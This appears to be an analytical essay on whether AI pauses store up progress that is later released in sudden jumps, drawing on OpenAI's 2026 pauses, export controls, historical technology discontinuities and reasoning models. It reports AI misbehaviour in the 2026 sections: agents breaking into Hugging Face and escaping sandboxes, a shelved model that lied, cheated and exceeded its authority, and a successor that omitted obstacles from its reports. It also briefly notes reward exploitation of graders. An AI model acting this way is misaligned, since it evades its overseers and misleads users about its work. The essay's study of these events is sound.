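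A second reply is that regulators could lift a ban in stages. If they doubled the limit on the size of training runs on the day the ban ended and again every three months, a sixteenfold increase would take nine months. But they would need to keep their authority over every developer throughout. If the ban ended because an international agreement had collapsed, each developer would have reason to make the full sixteenfold increase before its rivals did.

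Companies can stage a release by limiting who may use a model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes two versions of one model from November 2026. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, to all its paying subscribers. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for work on cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply. Such staging slows the spread of a dangerous ability, but the best existing model still improves in one step.

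The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, rejects the assumption that progress would be smooth without a pause. It responds in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The article argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which could soon allow a thousand AIs to run, each smarter than a human. There is plenty of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much energy as a large light bulb.

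Using every available chip may not prevent a jump, because better methods may remain undiscovered. A pause could still do harm by letting more hardware accumulate before a jump that was coming anyway, and the decision to pause would depend on what people did with the extra time. MIRI argues that safety work needs a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. If so, earlier months are worth as much as later ones. MIRI also sees no reason why building stronger AIs as fast as possible would teach developers to control them.

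MIRI accuses Altman of using the overhang argument as an excuse, because he went on to build far more computing hardware. The criticism is strong if he wanted to reach AGI while computing power was scarce, since more data centres would let OpenAI run more copies of it, but weaker if he was worried about unused hardware, since a company can use chips as soon as it buys them.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

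The industry-wide pause that the 2023 letter requested never took place. The holds of 2026 were short, and the developers imposed them on themselves.

On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited use, the model had failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and the company used those failures to design new tests.

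In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at practice tasks. At that point, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

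The second training pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting training.

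These pauses were too short to show up in measures of AI progress. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, or a rise of about 15 points a year. At this rate, the index rises 0.6 points in two weeks and less than half a point in 11 days. It isn't accurate enough to show changes that small. For example, Lee gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October.

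GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, soon after the first training pause. Lee puts it four points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain equal to about three months of progress at the recent rate. But in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found no gain on its main index, where both models scored 61. On the firm's coding index, Astra scored two points higher than Sol and used a third as many tokens. Neither set of results is strong evidence about the pause, because OpenAI may have completed most of Astra's training before the pause began.

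The pauses also slowed the work that creates slack. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, engineers had yet to move much of its work with Astra to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. So the company can't have built up as slack all the progress it would otherwise have made.

Some measures add a lasting overhead. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation it monitors. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, about two months of growth in its spending on computation would cover this. Such an overhead slightly lowers the level of progress, but does not build up slack that could be used later.

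### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, that the company had planned to launch it in October. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority or how it reported its work to users.

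The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) scored the new model at 62, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra. A release in September had shown no gain on the same firm's index, so this increase could look like stored progress coming out at once.

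The jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's performance could equally be ordinary progress. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October with half the improvement, its record would show two small steps instead of one larger one. Outsiders would need scores for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to tell how much of its improvement went into GPT-6.2 Astra.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because Artificial Analysis has changed its index. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later, a revised index put the two models level at 53. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable 5.2. OpenAI therefore gained ground on Anthropic since the first comparison but lost ground since the second. The gap also depends on the effort setting. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 when Fable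 5.2 runs below its maximum.

Tests of practical work are no more decisive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. They had introduced the benchmark only that month, so there was no earlier trend to compare the result with. Epoch AI had tried six models on its own staff's work in October and concluded that they couldn't yet automate it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, concluded the same about the newer models. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, so there was no leap past it, though the models could have improved without reaching it.

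The hold didn't stop progress at other companies. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February. A later Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took the lead on Artificial Analysis' index, and Fable 5.2 then passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's release came after all of these and scored 62, so it didn't raise the best public score on that index.

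The delay may not have made OpenAI's models much safer than its previous release. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It may still be safer than the shelved model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. If they continue to do so, OpenAI will stay somewhat behind its earlier path instead of catching up in a jump.

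Anthropic also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Fable 5.2 came out in November, and Hindustan Times reports that it scored 69.9 per cent on a difficult programming test, against 56.3 per cent for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached 65.5 per cent, so the best score rose by only 4.4 points.

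The new model scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This looks more like a jump, but two generations of scores are too few to establish a trend, and no evidence links the improvement to the paused environments.

### Chip exports to China

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. These controls have lasted far longer than the pauses of 2026. They cover only one country's firms, so they are more like a hold on some developers than a hold on all. Chips that Chinese firms can't buy don't have to go unused, because American developers have been eager to buy as many as they can get.

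Chinese developers can still improve their methods and learn from foreign models. Their best open models trail the leading American ones by less than a year, despite about four years of controls. The controls probably add to the lag, but so do other factors, such as smaller budgets. These causes are harder to separate because the rules have changed repeatedly, leaving no single date on which to look for a sudden change.

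If export controls on chips ended, Chinese firms could apply the methods they had developed under scarcity to many more chips. Suppose one firm is six months behind the leaders and can suddenly buy all the chips it wants. It could make six months' worth of progress by catching up, which would be a large step for the firm but wouldn't advance the frontier. It could go further only if its methods were better than the leaders', and American developers could already be using any methods it had published.

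## What other technologies show about sudden jumps

The pauses of 2026 were short and the export controls cover only one country, so AI's history provides little evidence of how often progress jumps. Other technologies have much longer records. AI Impacts' low starting estimate for a jump in AI and Shah's figure of about 5 per cent both come from those records.

In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps extremely low. At that point it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress, knew of several other likely cases, and was still looking. Its full study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and counts 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 separate events.

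### How the study found its jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. Many came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora or responding to a bounty offer. The researchers found others by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They never finished examining around fifty of the suggestions.

Before measuring each jump, the researchers judged whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential and how far back the current trend went. Because many old trends are sparse or uneven, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend. Only 20 of the 88 jumps passed this test, and 14 of those, caused by ten events, were worth at least a hundred years of progress.

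Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events and suggests tentative explanations for most of them.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
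| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 | A better cable, after a long search for money |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
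| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A very busy crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile must be very fast to get that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

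Some of these jumps had little to do with neglected profits. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, which also suggests that shipowners had been right not to build one that big.

The second transatlantic telegraph cable is closer to a case of visible slack. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858, which proved the idea was feasible. Its promoter, Cyrus Field, couldn't raise enough money for another attempt until 1864, because the public had lost confidence. His next cable snapped at sea in 1865, and he succeeded a year later. The delay in funding resembles Shleifer and Vishny's account of backers who withdraw after a loss, although investors had good reason to doubt a technology that kept failing. Field also couldn't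 start small, because a cable had to cross the whole ocean before it could carry any messages.

The slack in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, was undiscovered until 1986. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but that year researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature. By 1988 others had found related materials that worked at around 125 kelvin. The record temperature jumped even though researchers exploited the discovery very quickly.

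### Choosing the measure and the sample

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump of 2,085 years that AI Impacts found for a 140-character message therefore exists only for short messages.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate before the *Great Eastern*. Extending that curve, instead of the usual straight line or exponential, shrinks the ship's jump from about 400 years to between 11 and 13.

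In a published conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said he suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. He suggested that even nuclear weapons would look like business as usual on a graph of destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry. Christiano answered that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and that hardly anyone could name a technology that had arrived the way Yudkowsky expected AI to.

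AI Impacts' sample has the opposite bias, because its researchers were looking for jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a clear jump of at least a hundred years. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the sample. He guessed that a third of the big jumps, or four technologies in 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests.

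A commenter who knew AI Impacts' work compared the two lists. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and confirmed three. At that rate about five of his 12 would be confirmed, so his guess of four was reasonable, though seven cases is a very small sample. The commenter also noted that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are broad enough to contain many separate technologies. A jump somewhere in such a category is more likely than a jump in any one technology in it.

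A technology is much less likely to have a sudden jump in a particular decade than at some point in its history. Sempere estimated that about 10 per cent of technologies ever have a large, clear jump, and that each of these has about a 1 per cent chance of jumping in a given year. A technology picked at random therefore has about a 1 per cent chance per decade. For AI, he raised the two figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent, based on his forecasting experience rather than a formal method, which gives a chance of between 5 and 6 per cent per decade.

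Grace concluded from the finished study that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, they accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. They also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this quick observation needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

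### Progress after an interruption

AI Impacts' method can't detect slack that built up while progress was held back, because it counts a return to the old trend as a jump of zero. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern and answered the title's question "No". He searched several hundred graphs for cases in which a law, war or other outside cause had interrupted progress while an important input kept improving, and in which progress then caught up rapidly. The graphs came from the study of jumps and from a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies.

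The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Two years of extremely rapid progress followed, but the record didn't quite reach the old trend before it stalled again. Heninger notes that few people put much money into the record, and that someone might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

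The graph of optical fibre capacity looked the most like stored slack, because capacity stalled and then rose quickly back to its trend. But no outside event had interrupted the work. The cause was that the fourth generation of fibre needed three major changes that worked only together, while most generations had needed one. Engineers couldn't make the gradual gains that the efficient-market argument predicts, because part of the improvement wouldn't have given them part of the gain, so they waited longer and took a bigger step.

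American Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely, and industrial methods improved in the meantime. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, a commenter proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty limited fleets between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger found a possible catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's. He didn't trust the data, which seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that the size of a navy depends mostly on the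 international situation. Another participant similarly said that the United States built the carriers because it was at war.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its main input, that input improves more slowly.

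The last reason helps explain why land speed came closest. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing couldn't slow the engines' development. AI developers, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog argued that AI might still be unusual, because most technologies are limited by research, while AI might be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

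Heninger's result makes a jump after a pause less likely, but it doesn't clearly support the market mechanism. If a pause stores up profitable improvements, competitors should rush to use them when it ends, and progress should catch up quickly. The lack of such cases suggests that slack didn't build up, that the restrictions never fully ended, or that people were slow to use what had become available. Only the last would count against the mechanism.

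### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were visible slack only briefly. According to AI Impacts, even physicists didn't generally think them possible until a few years before their first use. Nobody had rejected the investment or was waiting for the bomb to become cheaper, which undermines the explanation that AI Impacts illustrated with fast guns. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible, which suggests that the bomb had been worth building before anyone knew how.

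The first atomic bombs gave no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, but a government at war was buying a military advantage, so whether they were profitable depends on what is counted. One atomic bomb needed one aircraft, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needed many aircraft and crews, which cost far more than the ordinary bombs. The cost of delivering an explosion may therefore have fallen abruptly. Explosive power became cheaper later. Using a 2013 American plan to build 3,000 weapons, AI Impacts very roughly estimates a cost of $400 per ton of TNT equivalent. That is about a fortieth of the cost per ton for an additional bomb in 1946.

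A nuclear chain reaction also requires a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a bomb a thousandth as powerful and improve it. But AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

The American government acted promptly, as the efficient-market argument would predict, but the atomic bomb still brought a sudden jump in explosive power per kilogram. Rivalry between countries couldn't have spread the gain over earlier decades, because nobody knew then that there was anything to exploit. The project was also substantial. Christiano estimated that the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending, and that the bomb took a couple of per cent of all munitions spending. He thinks it's no coincidence that the country spending so much on weapons built the bomb first.

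### The Wright brothers

Profit was the premise that failed most clearly for the Wright brothers, who first flew in 1903, as Christiano had suggested. Many people could see that powered flight might be possible, but the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet.

Sempere counts the Wright brothers' work as a big jump because they progressed much faster than anyone before them. AI Impacts' airspeed records begin in 1903, so they leave out the first flight. Between then and 1976, they contain only one jump of more than ten years' progress, a British jet's record in 1956. Once aeroplanes existed, their makers could improve them in small steps and sell the intermediate versions.

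Those small steps still produced a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Wrights' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft couldn't fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

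The opportunity to fly across the Atlantic was visible, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for it. Several teams prepared to compete when the contest resumed after the First World War. Competition couldn't make the crossing gradual, because an aeroplane that comes down halfway sets no speed record for the crossing. The builders had been making money from aircraft with shorter ranges, so an observer who followed range and speed separately could have seen the jump coming.

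### AlphaGo

AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In the conversation that Christiano and colleagues published, he tried to estimate how far AlphaGo and its successors had moved ahead of the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind rated AlphaZero, a later program, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five, which put AlphaZero about 11 years ahead of the trend.

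Christiano attributed at least two of those years to faster hardware during play, and thought DeepMind's rating method overstated the gain. His final guess was a jump of about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial one. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked a flattering measure in hindsight, but Christiano replied that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. He conceded that ten years was much more than the five he had first suggested.

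Specialists could probably see much of the slack in Go programs, if Yudkowsky is right that AlphaGo added little to existing methods. The slack was also easy to exploit in steps, since DeepMind built a series of versions, each stronger than the last. But better Go programs earned almost nothing, and Christiano says extremely little had been invested in them. DeepMind put far more engineering into its first version than any earlier team had put into the game. A commenter on Sempere's post likewise described AlphaGo as a jump in resources rather than in technology.

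Programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go. AI Impacts looked at the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. This fits Christiano's claim that crowded fields progress more smoothly. But the ratings covered at most an early version of the neural-network methods that had transformed Go, and Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for a simple, general program rather than the strongest possible chess player.

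### Competition or difficulty

All three cases are compatible with the efficient-market argument, because at least one of its premises failed in each. But this is weak support, since a defender can usually look back at any jump and find that one of the five premises failed. Evidence that progress is smoother where the premises hold would support the argument more strongly.

AI Impacts found fewer sudden jumps in measures of an overall purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, than in mere features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 features of products averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six measures of product performance averaged 0.3. The three measures closest to value for money had none, though they were also the hardest to measure. People try hardest to improve what they care about, so competition could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that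 a rich or determined person can make a bridge longer or a tower taller by spending more on a single project, but can't make cotton suddenly cheaper that way.

Two other results suggest that progress can be smooth without a market. Technical features, such as the highest temperature at which a material superconducts, had only one jump each on average, although few customers pay for them directly. Particle accelerators, which physicists build for research and mostly with public money, had no jump of ten years or more on any of three measures. This may be because improving an accelerator takes a lot of work.

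The difficulty of making improvements would by itself make jumps rare in almost any technology. If difficulty alone and competition would each keep nine trends in ten smooth, we can't tell which is responsible from finding that nine in ten are smooth. If difficulty is responsible, the record is a guide to AI only if AI is equally hard to improve. If competition is responsible, the record applies only where AI developers know about the slack, can profit from exploiting it a part at a time, and are free to act.

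A more direct test would measure how long people waited to make improvements they already knew how to make. The few examples here vary widely. The American government began work on the atomic bomb almost at once, the second Atlantic cable took eight years, and American steelmakers took 15 years to adopt the basic oxygen furnace. AI Impacts also lists technologies that people may have failed to pursue despite an incentive, including airships, the use of nuclear explosives in construction and, in some countries, fracking. It hasn't investigated these cases, and laws or public opposition could explain several of them.

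## Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 as a test

Reasoning models allow this kind of measurement in AI. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Researchers had published parts of the method by 2022, but OpenAI didn't release the first such model, o1-preview, until September 2024. If those parts were visible slack, anyone defending the efficient-market argument has to explain why about two years passed before that release.

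### Learning from right and wrong answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned only to predict text from web pages and e-books. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics with a numerical answer, without showing it how to solve them. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simple program rewarded the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to produce text like the rewarded answers and less likely to produce text like the others.

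The size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the other 15. If r is an answer's reward, its score is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, it scores about 3.9, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

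After 10,400 rounds of this, each with 32 problems, the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, as more of them included checks and alternative approaches. When Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length late in training, scores and lengths both jumped, because the old limit had been holding the model back slightly.

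They avoided using a second AI model to grade the answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. A fixed check is much harder to fool, but few exist outside fields such as mathematics and programming, since work such as writing has no equivalent of a numerical answer.

### Spending more on each answer

Operators can improve a trained model's results by letting it reason for longer, by taking the most common of many answers, or by having a separate scoring program pick the best one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives AIME results for all three methods. With one long answer per problem, o1 scored 74 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83 per cent. Using a learned scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent, 19 points more than a single answer, with about a thousand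 times as much computation.

Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time and no single mistake appears more than 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will win almost every large vote. But if one mistake appears 40 per cent of the time, voting will make the result worse. Better training made extra attempts more valuable. Voting over 64 attempts raised the score of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, but it raised o1-preview's from 44.6 to 56.7 per cent.

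A model's score can depend heavily on which of its solutions are submitted. A version of o1 with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 solutions to each problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI's system selected the submissions, and would have averaged 156 with random ones. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could already produce the programs that earned the higher score, but the system couldn't reliably select them.

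*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), published a month before o1-preview, had already argued for using more computation on each answer. It reports that the best way to use the extra computation depends on how hard the problem is. Choosing the method to suit each problem was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation let it beat a model 14 times larger.

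### What people knew by the end of 2023

The simplest of these techniques, chain-of-thought prompting, dates from 2022. The user asks the model to think step by step, and the model writes out its reasoning without any new training. Another technique, process supervision, trains a grader to judge each step of a solution instead of only the result.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed many such techniques nine months before o1-preview and measured each by its "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C and using the technique performs as well as a model trained with compute C′ without it, the gain is C′/C.

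| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained grader | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training the grader on individual steps | About 8 on a mathematics test | About 0.001% | No increase |
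| Organising copies of a model into an agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. But most of the techniques they examined had a gain above five, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original. They cited an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so 1 per cent would have been $500,000. Far more firms could afford that than the full cost of training a frontier model. They expected researchers to find more techniques and combine them, but didn't know how much combining them would add.

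Developers were already using some of this slack, since many commercial systems relied on such techniques. Many leading laboratories had also long wanted to go further by combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an investor's interview with some of the people behind o1. In late 2023, press reports about an OpenAI project called Q* gave rivals a hint that the company was making progress on reasoning.

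Specialists recognised the approach on the day o1 was announced. Van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024) discussed it that day in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, an online chat about AI and mathematical proof. Rute found it very reminiscent of methods that combined search with reinforcement learning and already worked for computer-checked proofs. So the component techniques and the goal were visible, but a working method for a general language model was not. OpenAI had reportedly been working on such a method since 2023, and for part of that time the method was probably private slack.

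### Why it took about two years

Earlier models may have been too weak to benefit from reinforcement learning, which needs some right answers to reward. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a set of 16 answers has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a right one. That chance rises to 15 per cent if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and to 93 per cent if it succeeds 15.6 per cent of the time, which was DeepSeek's starting score on AIME. Developers can begin with easier problems, so a weak model slows this kind of training but doesn't rule it out. Davidson and colleagues observed that many other techniques also start to work only when models are large enough.

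Newer models had another advantage. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some reasoning from earlier AI systems before reinforcement learning began.

A footnote in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* suggests that weakness isn't the whole explanation. It mentions an earlier version of R1 that DeepSeek based on its V2.5 model. The first V2 model, from May 2024, scored slightly below the original GPT-4 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. If V2.5 was good enough to train this way, GPT-4 may have been good enough in early 2023. But the index covers many skills besides mathematics, and the early version of R1 may have been much worse than the one DeepSeek released.

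Researchers may also have been using the wrong training method. Before R1, developers usually trained a model on human demonstrations first and then used reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues argue that this can limit a model's reasoning, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that the model needs to learn. They also found that AI graders became unreliable in long training runs. A laboratory that followed the usual practice could have worked hard on reasoning and still got disappointing results.

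The cost of training explains little of the delay. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement-learning phase of R1. If a month of AI progress creates $1 billion of value, as in the earlier model of slack, and the developer keeps 10 per cent of it, a method worth six months of progress would earn the developer $600 million. Even at a cost of $20 million, the research would be worth doing if its chance of success were above about 3 per cent.

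Running the finished model costs much more. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord attributes most of the early gain to longer reasoning, which in his example used about 30 times as many tokens. A company that expected few customers to pay for that had less reason to hurry. But it could have offered long reasoning only to those who wanted it, as OpenAI later did, so the cost doesn't fully explain the delay either.

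Applying DeepSeek's published method to an open model from 2023 would test whether earlier models were too weak. If the method worked well, that would show the slack had existed for at least a year before anyone used it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the open models of 2023 were much weaker than GPT-4.

### How fast rivals followed

Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, three competitors surpassed o1-preview within five and a half months of its release. On the September 2026 edition of Epoch's index, o1-preview scores 135.8. R1, released about four months later, scores 139.7. A version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released the day after R1, scores 136.2, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from late February 2025, scores 141.8.

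OpenAI released the full o1, which scores 142.7, in December. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1 held the top position for just over three months, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas GPT-4 had led for about a year.

OpenAI had tried to protect its lead by showing users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which made it harder for rivals to train their own models on the full reasoning. It cited competitive advantage as one of its motives. DeepSeek then published its method along with R1, which was released before the fall in Nvidia's shares described earlier.

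The contrast between two years and four months suggests that competitors already had the money, chips and skill they needed, but lacked either the method or enough confidence that one existed. Some had probably started before September 2024, in which case their work took longer than four months. Still, the quick response fits the argument that several firms will exploit slack once they know it is valuable.

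### How large the jump was

The index also gives a rough measure of the jump. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 at its release in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 in June 2024, a pace of 3.0 points a year. The next step, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview, was 5.8 points. It would have taken about 23 months at the old pace but took less than three, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of about 20 months.

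A different baseline gives a much smaller jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the earlier pace at 8.3 points a year, using models from December 2021 onwards. At that rate, the step would have taken a little over eight months, and the jump is less than six. A third baseline, Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning training, rises by about 6.4 points a year.

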